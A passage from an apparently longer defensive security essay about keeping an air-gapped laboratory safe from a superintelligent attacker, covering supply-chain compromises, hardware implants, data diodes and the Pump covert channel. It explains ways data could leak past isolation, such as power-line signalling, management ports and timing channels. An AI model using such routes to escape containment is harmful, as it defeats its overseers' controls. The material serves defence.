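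In a study by Green and colleagues, no single source contained all the facts an attacker needs. A controller program copied from an engineer's laptop had comments such as "Valve number 2", but the same program read directly from the controller had none and was extremely difficult to interpret. The piping diagram showed one-way valves that no software command could override. The researchers had built the plant themselves, so their study lists the facts an attacker needs but does not measure how long a stranger would take to find them.

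Attackers need less information to cause cruder damage. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (2022) considers an attacker who has only an abstract piping diagram, can falsify one sensor, and wants to cause damage or an emergency shutdown as fast as possible. This attacker can't reliably predict what a false reading will do, but may not care. Attackers can also learn from the library functions that many controller programs reuse. *PCaaD* (2021) explores how they could recognise these functions and work out part of an industrial process automatically, without studying each plant.

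### How plants give themselves away

Targets publish a surprising amount about their own systems. When President Ahmadinejad toured Natanz in 2008, official photographs and footage showed the control screens behind him, with a dot for each centrifuge in a cascade. Langner matched the pattern of dots to the numbers in Stuxnet's code. Because he already had the code and knew what to look for, the pictures mostly confirmed the layout. An attacker with a good guess about a plant could use a photograph to check it in the same way.

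Routine documents may reveal more. A public tender lists the makes, models and quantities that a site wants to buy. A job advertisement asks for experience with a particular version of the control software, and a supplier's website describes the installation as a success story. If a tender reveals eight of the laboratory's 20 settings and an advertisement reveals two more, the million possible configurations fall to 4,096 and then to 1,024. A supplier's backup of the project file would reveal the other ten settings, and the supplier probably keeps it on an ordinary office server.

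### Sabotaging software that anyone can obtain

An attacker can avoid most of this research by choosing a target that is the same everywhere. The malware mentioned earlier, which corrupted calculations and never touched a controller, worked this way. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) disclosed it in April 2026 and dated its main components to the summer of 2005. The name fast16 had appeared in 2017 in leaked US National Security Agency files, in a list of programs that the agency's operators might find on a target computer, with a note that there was nothing to see and they should carry on.

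Fast16 changed a program as Windows read it from disk, leaving the stored file untouched. It had 101 rules for recognising short stretches of code, and it inserted instructions that altered the results where they matched. SentinelOne found matches in three engineering packages. Symantec's *Fast16*, published in May, confirmed one of these, LS-DYNA, and added another, AUTODYN. Both simulate crashes and explosions. The malware acted only on simulations in which high explosives compressed a material to a density that uranium reaches inside a nuclear weapon. It then gradually lowered the reported pressure, so engineers would have concluded that a sound design had failed.

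Fast16's victims could have caught it by repeating the calculation on a separate system, but a colleague's computer would probably have produced the same wrong answer because the malware copied itself across the local network. Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed inconsistencies in the results. David Albright, the physicist who studied the Natanz centrifuges, said in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that reductions of 1 to 5% would probably not have looked unusual. Nobody has published how Fast16 first got in or what damage it did. Albright thinks the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium point to Iran as the target, but he could not exclude another country, such as North Korea or possibly Syria.

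Fast16's makers could buy or copy the simulation software, take it apart and test their changes on an ordinary computer, without a wiring diagram or a hall full of centrifuges to practise on. But they had to know which programs the engineers used, in which versions and for what, and academic papers revealed some of that. Albright says that publications showed both programs in use in Iran at the time. Publications apparently still reveal this kind of information, since the Institute for Science and International Security (2024), which Albright heads, used recent Iranian studies to identify modelling relevant to nuclear weapons.

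The attackers' choice of software versions is harder to explain from public sources. Fast16 had tailored code for up to ten builds of the software, and its makers seem to have added support for an older build after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers went back to an earlier version after getting odd results, and that the attackers then added support for it. If that is right, somebody was keeping the attackers informed. The attackers could also have covered old versions as a precaution, but then they would more naturally have covered them all from the start.

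The Chinese security company Antiy also thinks the attackers did extensive reconnaissance. Antiy's *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* praises SentinelOne's technical work but criticizes its timeline and motives. Antiy is right about the timeline. SentinelOne placed fast16 five years before Stuxnet by comparing the year fast16 was built with the year Stuxnet was discovered. Zero Day makes the same correction and notes that Stuxnet's makers registered its control domains in November 2005. Antiy also argues that SentinelOne, which sells to the US government, timed the disclosure to intimidate Iran during a crisis. It offers no direct evidence of that, and the motive wouldn't change what the code does, which Symantec checked independently.

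### What the owner can do

The laboratory could have one person read every tender, job advertisement, conference talk and press photograph before release. A tender can describe what a machine has to do and leave model numbers and drawings for shortlisted bidders who have signed a confidentiality agreement. An advertisement can ask for experience with industrial controllers without naming the version. Anything already published is probably archived somewhere, so the laboratory should assume that attackers have it and, where practical, change the settings it reveals.

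Varying the configuration makes such research go out of date. Engineers can give machines, folders and network addresses names and numbers that differ from the defaults and from those at sister sites. They should choose these at random, because a more intelligent attacker could predict the ones a person would pick. Iran's later changes to its cascades would have disabled one of Stuxnet's payloads, although Iran does not seem to have made them for that reason. A technician who expects the standard arrangement may make a dangerous mistake, so emergency controls should stay standard and staff need an accurate record of every change.

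That record is worth stealing, as are the commented programs and piping diagrams. Green and colleagues note that sites normally store such documents on conventional office computers, where ordinary hacking tools can reach them. The laboratory should move them onto the isolated network, then list every supplier that holds a copy. Contracts can require suppliers to keep the files encrypted and offline and to erase them when the work ends, though the owner can rarely verify the erasure. Staff should wipe an old controller before selling or scrapping it, because a buyer would otherwise get both the program and a device on which to test an attack.

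None of these measures helps against an attack on standard software. To guard against one, the laboratory needs to repeat important calculations on a computer that has never been connected to the other 60, a check that would have foiled fast16. Using a different program as well is better, but fast16 targeted two competing programs, so the laboratory should also compare some results with a physical experiment.

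### Is this security through obscurity?

Security specialists distrust protection that depends on keeping a design secret. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and replacing a leaked design is much harder than replacing a key. Secrecy also keeps out honest reviewers who might have found the flaws before attackers did.

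The objection is sound against an owner who hides the drawings instead of fixing the plant. The 20 settings are a poor substitute for a key. A modern 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 equally likely values, while the settings have at most a million combinations, and every electrician who has worked on the cooling system knows some of the settings. But publishing them could still help an attacker, who would otherwise have to spend time finding them out, usually by approaching staff or suppliers, and might be noticed.

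To find out how much the laboratory depends on secrecy, the owner can give a trusted tester the complete drawings and ask what damage malware designed from them could do. If it could overheat the building, the laboratory needs a thermal cut-out that no computer controls, even if the drawings never leak.

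## Bringing in updates, data and equipment

The suppliers who hold the laboratory's drawings often write its software too, and the laboratory can't stop accepting deliveries from them. Virus definitions go out of date within days, programs need patches, researchers want new reference data, and a failed power supply needs a replacement. With each delivery, the laboratory trusts everyone who made or handled it, including the supplier's programmers, the people who wrote any free components they used, and the courier.

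The usual safeguard for software is a digital signature. The supplier signs a file with a private key, and the customer uses the matching public key to check that the file came from the supplier and hasn't changed since it was signed. A valid signature doesn't prove that the file is harmless, because an attacker may have added malicious code before the supplier signed it.

### Attacks that came through suppliers

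In 2014 at least three makers of industrial control software had infected installers on their own websites, according to *ICS Focused Malware* (2014), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems. Intruders had apparently broken into the sites and replaced the genuine installers with copies containing Havex, malware that gives an attacker remote access. An engineer could easily have carried an infected installer into an isolated plant, since it came from the vendor's own website. Havex depended on outside command servers, of which SecurityWeek reports 146, so it could not have received commands inside the plant. It could still have done damage by accident. In ICS-CERT's tests, quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2014), the payload intermittently crashed several common programs that use OPC, a standard for exchanging data between industrial systems.

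*Tick Group Weaponized Secure USB Drives to Target Air-Gapped Critical Systems*, published in 2018 by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes malware from an espionage group called Tick. The malware waited for one type of USB drive, made by a South Korean defence company and meant to be certified as secure. When someone plugged one in, the malware ran a program hidden near the end of the drive's storage, where ordinary file commands can't reach. It then wrote the computer's name and the time back to the drive. The malware worked only on Windows XP and Server 2003, although it apparently dates from 2012, when newer versions were available. Unit 42 infers that Tick was targeting isolated computers, which often run old software. That is reasonable, but Unit 42 had neither an altered drive nor the hidden program, so it couldn't tell whether Tick had got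 into the factory or tampered with the drives later.

The SolarWinds attack of 2020 reached far more organisations. Attackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence broke into the system that built Orion, a network-monitoring program, and inserted malicious code. SolarWinds signed that code along with its own, and about 18,000 customers received it in ordinary updates. The code waited for up to two weeks before it contacted the attackers, who then broke further into the networks of a small fraction of those customers. An isolated network that used Orion could have received the same update, but the code would have had no way to contact the attackers.

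In the xz case, the attacker became a supplier of the software, a free compression tool included in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to xz for more than two years, became a maintainer, and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor. On some systems, it let the holder of a secret key run commands through the SSH login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and exposed the backdoor 34 days after its release, before it had reached most stable versions of Linux. A distant attacker could not have used the backdoor on an air-gapped computer, because that required connecting to the login service.

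The most instructive recent case is the attack on TanStack, a family of free libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026). SLSA, the project behind a standard for secure software building, explains how in *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). The attacker proposed a change to the code, and an automated system ran it with privileges that a stranger's code should never have had. The code planted altered files in a store of components that the release system also used. When the release system next ran, the altered files read a temporary credential from that system's memory and published the packages.

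Each package carried a valid signed record naming the correct project, build service and procedure. The record was accurate because the genuine system had built the packages while running the attacker's code. The SLSA project argues that a build system meeting its stricter standard would have kept the stored components separate and blocked this route. That is probably right, but a customer can rarely inspect a supplier's build system. The malware stole credentials and spread to other packages, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). On an isolated network, it could not have sent the credentials out.

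None of the public accounts of these five attacks documents an infection behind an air gap. All the attacks except Tick's needed a live connection to be of much use to the attacker. Sabotage doesn't need one, as the tax-software update that spread the destructive NotPetya malware in 2017 shows. Attacking through suppliers also suits a distant attacker with superior intelligence unusually well. Suppliers' computers are connected to the internet, so the attacker can break into them by defeating software, and the laboratory's staff then carry the tampered products inside.

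### Equipment that arrives altered

Soviet spies bugged machines that had no network connection. In 1983 another country warned the United States that it had found a Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. The next year, in an operation called Project GUNMAN, the NSA replaced most of the electronic equipment at the American embassy in Moscow and took about 11 tons of it home to examine. On 23 July 1984 a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch and X-rayed the whole machine. The agency eventually found implants in 16 IBM typewriters, 13 from Moscow and three from the consulate in Leningrad (Maneki, 2012, *Learning from the Enemy*).

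These typewriters printed with a ball that turned to the right letter, and small arms inside the machine moved in a different combination for each letter. The Soviets replaced the arms with ones that had magnets in their tips, and hid sensors in a metal bar that looked solid. The implant stored up to eight characters at a time and sent them in a short radio burst to a listening post nearby.

The Americans missed the implants for about eight years. The bursts were in the same frequency band as Soviet television, and the Soviets could turn the implants off remotely while inspectors were in the building. In 1978 a technician examined typewriters but X-rayed only the motor and power parts, which the battery-powered implants of that time left unchanged. The FBI later tried to find out who had used the bugged machines, but the State Department routinely destroyed such records every two years. Maneki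 thinks Soviet intelligence probably fitted the implants while the typewriters were in customs. A skilled technician would have needed about half an hour for each.

The NSA did something similar to computers. *N.S.A. Devises Radio Pathway into Computers* (Sanger and Shanker, The New York Times, 2014) reported that the agency had used radio since at least 2008 to read and alter data on computers without an internet connection. Some of the transmitters were inside ordinary-looking USB plugs and could reach relay stations up to eight miles away, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA can spy on computers via radio, Snowden leaks show*. MPR News' *NSA can monitor 100K computers worldwide* (2014) adds that the agency had small circuit boards installed in computers during shipping or by agents in the field, and names Chinese army units and Russian military networks among the targets.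 The 100,000 in that headline is the number of computers with NSA software, most of which was installed over networks, not the number with radio implants.

With such an implant, a thief doesn't have to wait for someone to carry a drive across the air gap. But somebody has to open the machine and put a receiver within range, so a distant attacker would have to recruit people to do both. An attacker who broke into a manufacturer's computers could alter a product's firmware remotely, but that wouldn't add a radio to a machine built without one.

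The laboratory can copy some of what the NSA did with the replacement equipment. The agency took each item apart and X-rayed it before shipping, so that it had records to check the item against later. It also sealed the equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets couldn't reproduce. The laboratory could buy ordinary models from a shop without saying who they are for, so an attacker would have to alter many units or guess the right one. It could also buy two of each model from different shops, then open both and compare them, though this won't reveal a change the factory made to every unit. NSA staff found that manufacturers' diagrams often didn't match the equipment delivered, so photographs of a known good unit are a better reference.

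### An import procedure

The steps below are for software and data, in the order in which staff should take them.

1. Fetch the file from the supplier on a separate computer used for nothing else.

2. Verify the signature, using a public key that the laboratory obtained earlier and keeps offline. A key downloaded with the file proves little, because whoever replaced the file could have replaced the key. Staff should also check any signed build record. In an attack on another popular package, axios, in March 2026, the malicious versions had no such record, according to AutoDoc Security Notes' *Last week I told you to check provenance* (2026). The same check would have passed the TanStack packages.

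3. Compare the file's fingerprint with copies obtained by different routes, such as a disc from the supplier or a download made by another customer. This could expose an installer that someone swapped on a website, as with Havex. It can't expose code that was in every copy, as at SolarWinds. For free software, the laboratory can compare the release with one that an independent group has built from the public source. SLSA notes that a clean rebuild would not have matched the poisoned TanStack packages. Part of the xz backdoor was also missing from the public source, although harmless differences of that kind were common enough that nobody looked.

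4. Hold the file for a set period, such as 30 days, and check for warnings before going on. An outside researcher spotted the TanStack attack within 20 minutes. The axios attacker introduced the malicious code within a three-hour window, according to Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*. A 30-day hold would have missed the first xz release by four days, and SolarWinds by about eight months. Holding works only if other customers install the file first and notice something wrong, so it does little against code that acts only at the laboratory.

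5. Test the update on a duplicate of the machines that will receive it, with no connection to anything else. Some of the tests should run with the clock set weeks ahead, since malicious code may wait as it did at SolarWinds. Testing is better at catching honest mistakes. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and one test machine could have revealed the fault.

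6. Carry the file in on a write-once disc, after inspecting its contents, and check the fingerprint again inside. Tick's hidden program would have stayed behind on the drive.

7. Add to the transfer log where the file came from, who approved it and which machines received it. If the supplier announces a year later that an update was malicious, staff can then find the affected machines within minutes. They should keep the record for as long as the machines are in use.

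A more intelligent attacker could probably write code that passed all seven steps. The attacker would still have to compromise the supplier before it signed the code, and make the code work without outside contact.

### Patching late or importing often

A patch removes a flaw that malware could use, but importing it gives malware a chance to enter. The number of patches has grown sharply because AI tools now find so many flaws. Microsoft was fixing around 100 flaws a month a year ago and fixed 1,093 in November 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). The October total was 1,413. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 for the year up to 30 November, 4.7 times the 2025 figure. Microsoft bundles most Windows fixes into one cumulative update for each version, so staff don't need ten times as many imports. But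 each update changes more code, which makes it harder to test.

Attackers have not used more of these flaws than before. KBY Technologies found 21 marked as exploited in 2026, compared with 23 in 2025. But installing patches late may have become more dangerous. *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026) quotes Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, who thinks AI is better at working out a flaw from its patch than at finding and exploiting new flaws in closed-source software. If so, each patch helps attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it. According to *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026), Google's Project Zero will also publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, even if they haven't been fixed, and will shorten the wait to 30 days in 2028.

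Some patches matter much less behind an air gap. Attackers were already using only one of the flaws fixed in the November release. It made Outlook connect to a server they controlled, which an isolated computer can't reach. However, 535 of that month's fixes, or 49%, were for flaws that let someone already on a computer gain more rights, and malware that arrived on a drive could use those flaws.

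A rough calculation helps to set the interval. It uses the earlier 3.5% yearly chance that the laboratory's ordinary transfers, all checked, bring in malware. It assumes that each month between a patch's release and its installation adds 5 percentage points to the chance that this malware takes over the network. This figure and the risks per update below are invented. If staff hold each update for a month and import updates n times a year, the average delay is 1 + 6/n months. Late patching then adds 3.5% × 5% × (1 + 6/n) to the yearly risk. The table adds the risk that an update is malicious, and assumes that a malicious update always takes over the network.

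| Update imports a year | Yearly risk at 0.01% per update | Yearly risk at 0.1% per update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 52 | 0.7% | 5.3% |

The best number of imports per year is roughly the square root of the ratio of 1.05% to the risk per update, or about ten at a risk of 0.01% and three at 0.1%. Monthly or quarterly imports are therefore sensible for most purposes, and weekly ones are hard to justify. Because of the square root, the answer isn't very sensitive to the invented figures. If faster exploits made each month of delay four times as dangerous, the best number would only double.

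In this example, holding updates for a month adds about 0.18 percentage points to the yearly risk. With 12 imports a year, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of each import by more than about 0.015 percentage points.

Some patches shouldn't wait for the next scheduled import. If a flaw lets malware run as soon as someone inserts a drive or opens a common type of document, the laboratory should shorten the hold and import the fix separately. The computers that fetch and scan files are outside the isolated network, so staff can patch them and update their virus definitions every day without another transfer into the network.

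## Sending data one way through hardware

Under the import procedure, someone at the laboratory carries a disc across the air gap for every delivery. A data diode could replace the disc, letting files in all day while preventing anything from going back through the link. Without the air gap, the remaining protection depends on which direction the diode lets data flow.

### Light source, detector and proxies

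A fibre-optic link usually has two strands, one for each direction, with a light source at one end of each strand and a detector at the other. To make a diode, manufacturers often leave out the light source on the receiving side and the matching detector on the sending side, as *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes. The receiving side can then detect light but cannot produce any.

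Story and den Besten built a data diode for about 70 dollars, while commercial ones can cost more than 100,000 dollars (*Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, 2026). They joined two small boxes that convert network cable to fibre, and covered the receiving box's light source with electrical tape. The sending box would not transmit unless it received light, so they split the fibre and sent part of the box's own light back to it.

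Most software can't use such a link unaided. To send a file over TCP, the internet's usual protocol for reliable delivery, two computers first exchange opening messages, and the receiver then acknowledges the data that arrives. Over a diode, the sender gets no reply to its opening message, so the connection fails. Diode products therefore have a proxy at each end, a computer that stands in for the other side. The sending proxy replies to the sender as if it were the destination, then passes the contents across in packets that need no reply. The receiving proxy reassembles them and opens a new connection to the real destination. Nexor, a diode supplier, calls this a protocol break in its *Data Diode FAQs*. The acknowledgement that the original sender gets proves only that the sending proxy has the data.

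A bare diode is the one-way hardware alone. A unidirectional gateway usually combines a diode with proxies, but according to Owl Cyber Defense's *What is a Data Diode & How Do Data Diodes Work?*, products sold as gateways can be any combination of hardware and software. Owl sells diodes and has a reason to criticize the alternatives, but it is still worth checking how a gateway blocks return traffic before buying it, because one that does so only in software is a kind of firewall.

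A security certificate may cover only part of a product. OPSWAT (2024) limited the evaluation of its optical diode product to the software modules that send and receive data, excluding the web interface, the configuration database and the connector.

### What each direction guarantees

Story and den Besten relate diodes to two formal security models. Under the Bell-LaPadula model, which concerns secrecy, a system's secrets are safe if information cannot leave it, even when malware controls the system. The Biba model concerns integrity, and under it less trusted systems cannot compromise a trusted system that cannot receive anything from them. A single diode enforces one of these conditions on the link where it is installed.

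| Diode points | Stops, through that link | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| out of a plant | commands and malware coming in | data leaking out |
| into a secret network | data leaking out | commands and malware coming in |

Story and den Besten's software sent a gigabit in 2.35 seconds at the fastest setting that never failed in their Linux tests. If the laboratory fitted the same equipment pointing outwards, malware could send out the whole terabyte in 8,000 × 2.35 = 18,800 seconds, or a little over five hours, compared with 167 years using removable media.

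Pointing the diode inwards prevents that but makes sabotage easier. An attacker who controls the computer that feeds the diode can send malware in, and later send it new instructions without waiting for the next disc. The attacker gets no report back, but may not need one to carry out sabotage. A chemical plant should therefore point its diode outwards and carry its updates in by hand. One diode can't provide both secrecy and protection from commands.

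Two diodes pointing in opposite directions make a two-way connection, even if each works perfectly. Malware inside can send data out through one and receive commands through the other. The only protection left is whatever inspects the traffic, which is the job of a guard.

The laboratory could instead receive its 30 monthly imports through an inward diode and keep carrying its five monthly exports out on write-once discs. A thief's orders could then arrive within seconds, but the thief would still get at most five replies a month.

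People can also provide a return path into the plant. Suppose a plant sends its temperature readings out through a diode to an engineer's office computer. An attacker who has taken over that computer can't send the plant a command, but can display a false temperature and wait for the engineer to call the control room. Operators should check their own instruments before acting on such a call.

### Why a more intelligent attacker gains nothing on the link

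Suppose that malware more intelligent than any human is running inside a secret network, behind an inward diode. To leak a file through the link, it has to make some computer outside behave differently depending on what the file contains. Let O stand for everything the outside computers do, p for the programs they run, and x for every signal that reaches them. Their behaviour depends only on these two things:

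O = f(p, x)

The diode contributes nothing to x, because no light comes back through it. The file and the malware therefore don't appear in the formula, and O is the same for every file and every program the malware could run. More intelligent malware would choose better among programs, but every program leaks zero bits through the link. The argument also works in reverse for a plant with an outward diode, where nothing outsiders do through the link can change what the plant's computers do.

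To get through a firewall, an attacker needs to find only one sequence of packets that triggers a flaw, and there are far too many possible sequences for the owner to test. Intelligence helps greatly in finding such a sequence, but none exists for a diode's return path.

The argument holds only if x does not depend on the secret by any other route. A more intelligent attacker would presumably ignore the diode and look for such a route.

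### Checking the assumptions

Surveyors should check the installation first. A single strand of fibre doesn't prove that a link is one-way, because some equipment sends and receives on the same strand using two colours of light. Surveyors should disconnect the fibre at the receiving unit and use a light meter to confirm that the unit emits no light. A unit with no light source is better still. The 70-dollar version still has one, and anyone who peeled off the tape could connect a second fibre.

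Management ports are probably the easiest place to make a mistake. Both proxies need patches and monitoring, and an administrator will want to manage them from one screen, but a management network that connects to both is a two-way path around the diode. Story and den Besten's test equipment had two such paths, because they joined the two computers with an ordinary network cable to automate their trials and also connected both to the campus network. That was harmless in an experiment, but an owner who copied the whole arrangement would have no isolation even if the diode worked.

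Electrical connections can carry signals back too. Some diodes use RS-232, an old standard for serial cables, and DZone's *Using Data Diodes for One-Way Information Transfer* warns that the control lines in these cables may let data return to the source. If the two sides share a power supply, malware on one side could vary how much current its computer draws, and a computer on the other side could read the pattern by measuring its own supply voltage. Separate power supplies remove this route. Sound, radio and heat can also carry data past a diode.

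Earlier sections have covered most of the other routes. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, warned in a 2022 draft of its guidance for reactors that a diode alone is not adequate protection. An attacker can get around it through suppliers, portable media, wireless connections or physical presence.

A manufacturer, or someone who intercepts the delivery, could also hide a light source or a radio in the receiving unit. A diode has few parts, so opening two units and comparing them is more practical than it would be for a server.

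### Flaws in diode products

Two published flaws in the Fox DataDiode, a Dutch product for high-security sites, show how such products can fail. *Fox DataDiode Proxy Server CSRF Vulnerability* (2014), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a weakness in the web page for managing the proxy. An attacker who tricked an administrator into opening a malicious file could take control of the proxy on the attacker's side and perhaps interrupt the flow of data. The diode itself was unaffected, and data could still flow only in the permitted direction.

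The flaw described in NVD's *CVE-2022-47526* (2023), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, was much more serious. It let a remote attacker write files of their choice on the downstream computer, which receives data from the diode, and then run code there without any action by a user. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-47526* (2023), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.8 out of 10. If the diode sends data into a secret network, the downstream computer is inside that network, so the attacker could run code there.

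Neither description suggests that data could flow backwards, which fits the argument about the hardware. The 2023 flaw also fits the table, since the attack travelled in the direction the diode allows. An owner with an inward diode should treat the receiving proxy as exposed to attack, patch it promptly and limit what else it can reach.

A smaller proxy program is easier to examine for such flaws. Story and den Besten counted 1,887 lines of code in their own program, pydiode, and 7,709 in UDPcast, an older free program. Lidi, from the French cybersecurity agency, has 3,592 lines of its own but relies on 887,355 lines written by others.

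### The cost of having no acknowledgements

A receiver on an ordinary link can request missing data again, but one behind a diode can't, so even rare losses matter. Suppose the laboratory imports a file of about 1.5 gigabytes, which fills a million packets, and the link loses one packet in 100,000 at random. On average, ten packets go missing. The chance that every packet arrives is 0.99999^1,000,000, or about 0.0045%, which is roughly one copy in 22,000.

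Error-correcting codes solve this by sending extra packets from which the receiver can work out the missing ones. In the simplest version, the sender treats each of 100 packets as a long number, adds them up and sends the total as a 101st packet. If one of the 100 goes missing, the receiver subtracts the other 99 from the total to recover it. This fails if two of the 101 are lost, which happens in about one block in 2 million. The file has 10,000 blocks, so the chance of a damaged copy falls to about 0.5%.

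More elaborate codes add several repair packets to each block, and the best can recover the block from any 100 packets that arrive. The table shows the results for the million-packet file.

| Method | Extra data sent | Chance of a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| no protection | none | 99.995% |
| every packet twice | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 repair packet per 100 | 1% | 1 in 200 |
| 2 repair packets per 100 | 2% | 1 in 580,000 |
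| 3 repair packets per 100 | 3% | 1 in 2.3 billion |

In practice, packet losses come in clusters. In the tests by Story and den Besten, 99.99% of the packet losses on Linux occurred because the receiving program was too slow and its memory buffer overflowed. The rest were unexplained and occurred at a rate of about one in 50 million, but up to 109 packets were lost close together in a single transfer. Three repair packets in a block could not replace that many.

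The remedy is to spread out each block's packets. If the sender takes one packet from each of 1,000 blocks in turn, a run of 109 lost packets removes only one packet from each of 109 blocks, and one repair packet per block is enough. The receiver needs about 150 megabytes of memory to hold the unfinished blocks. Pydiode uses a cruder method, sending a group of 100 packets and then sending the group again, so it can survive the loss of any 100 packets in a row.

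Story and den Besten sent a gigabit 10,000 times with each program and setting. Netcat, a common tool with no protection against loss, delivered 93.89% of the transfers intact. Lidi delivered 99.29% with its standard 2% of repair data and needed 50% to deliver them all. Making the receiver faster was often better than adding repair data. A bare test program with no error correction also delivered all 10,000 when it used a separate thread to save the data and kept to 500 megabits per second. When a single thread did all the work, however, slowing to that speed reduced the success rate from 99.6% to 33%.

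Even if all 10,000 transfers in such a test succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, at the 95% confidence level. Sending a terabyte takes 8,000 transfers of that size, so at that rate two or three might arrive damaged. Pydiode ends each transfer with a digital fingerprint of the data, which lets the receiver detect damage. The sender gets no report of it and will keep transmitting even if the receiver has crashed.

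The laboratory could have the sender repeat everything on a schedule, or someone inside could phone and ask for file 612 again. The phone call is an acknowledgement, and it gives malware inside the network a way to leak data. By choosing which one of 1,000 files to damage, the malware could send out about 10 bits. Repeats on a fixed schedule avoid this.

### The Pump

Some systems can't tolerate lost messages. For such systems, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) of the US Naval Research Laboratory proposed a device in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* that moves messages from a less secret system to a more secret one. The device does return acknowledgements, but under strict control.

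The Pump is a trusted buffer between the sender and the secret system. It stores each message and acknowledges it to the sender, then passes the message on and keeps a copy until the secret system confirms receipt. The sender never receives that confirmation. But if the buffer is full, the sender has to wait until the secret system removes a message, and malware in the secret system can control how long that takes.

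The wait is a covert channel. Malware inside could signal 0 with a wait of one time unit and 1 with a wait of two, while a partner program on the sender's side measures the waits. The last signal in any sequence takes either one unit or two, so the number of different sequences that fit into k units is

N(k) = N(k − 1) + N(k − 2)

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step. The channel therefore carries log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per time unit. Allowing more wait lengths raises the rate towards a limit of 1 bit per time unit.

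The Pump shrinks the channel by delaying each acknowledgement by a random amount. The average delay follows how quickly the secret system has recently accepted messages, so the sender slows to match and the buffer seldom fills. Malware that stalls to fill the buffer also lengthens the later delays, which slows its own signalling. Kang and Moskowitz chose a distribution with no maximum delay, because malware could otherwise send an unmistakable signal by waiting longer than the maximum. They concluded that the Pump cuts the channel to less than 1/n of its former capacity, where n is the number of messages the buffer holds.

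For example, if an acknowledgement takes a thousandth of a second, the ordinary channel could carry up to 1,000 bits per second. A Pump with room for 1,000 messages would reduce that to 1 bit per second. Stealing the laboratory's terabyte would then take about 250,000 years, but a 256-bit encryption key would leak in just over four minutes. In a later paper, *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang argued that capacity alone is not enough to measure the danger.

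The Pump's limit is also less certain than the diode's. Kang and Moskowitz examined three ways malware could exploit the delays. For one, in which it signals by changing the average delay, they called a full analysis quite complicated and wrote that they "feel" the limit still holds. They may well be right, but this is expert judgement about particular strategies and doesn't cover every program the malware could run. A more intelligent attacker might find a better strategy or a flaw in the Pump's software. For the laboratory, a diode with error correction and scheduled repeats is the safer choice.

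### Nuclear rules and current guidance

Diodes are most common in nuclear power stations and in government networks that handle classified information. A regulation issued in 2009 requires every American power reactor to have a cybersecurity plan, according to NRC OIG (2026), the inspector general's office at the US nuclear regulator. Operators often base their plans on the regulator's Regulatory Guide 5.71, whose current version dates from 3 February 2023 (Gavrilas, *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1*).

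The draft of that version describes an acceptable design with five security levels. Safety and security systems belong in Level 4, the innermost. Data may flow only from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, and the NRC prefers that hardware enforce this. The design protects the reactor from commands but does not keep its data secret, which is the right priority for a power station. Another clause weakens the one-way rule by letting equipment at a lower level start communications with a higher one by exception, if the operator supplies a full justification and a risk analysis. The diode no longer guarantees one-way flow for any system that such an exception reaches.

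Operators still have to bring updates to the computers behind the diode. Under the draft, they should ensure that an update contains no known malware and has not been altered in transit. These measures are less strict than the laboratory's import procedure, and they would not stop malware that a more intelligent attacker had written for one plant.

Outside the nuclear industry, the main American reference is NIST's guide to operational technology, SP 800-82. According to OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode*, NIST recommends unidirectional gateways for sending data such as sensor readings from a plant to a less secure office network. InfraShield, another vendor, reads British guidance on operational technology as supporting diodes, because old equipment that can't protect itself depends on a strong boundary. Both companies have products to sell, but their advice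 agrees with the NRC's on which way data should flow.

NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026), a package of American nuclear guidance released on 23 June, includes a second revision of Guide 5.71. Operators of new kinds of reactor can follow a separate regulation. The draft guide for it, NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), mentions diodes only as devices that "may be used" to limit the boundary of a secure zone. Neither guide is binding, and operators can propose other ways to satisfy the regulations.

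The softer wording may matter because some new reactors could be run remotely. Their control links can't use an outward diode, because it would block every remote command, including the operator's. The draft allows remote control only if it opens no wired or wireless path for an attack, which is hard for any two-way link to achieve. NRC staff are also studying whether "zero trust" designs, in which systems verify every request instead of trusting their own network, could replace or add to the current levels. Adding them would be sensible, but if they replaced the diodes, the reactor's protection would depend on software, where a more intelligent attacker has the advantage.

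## Inspecting files that must cross

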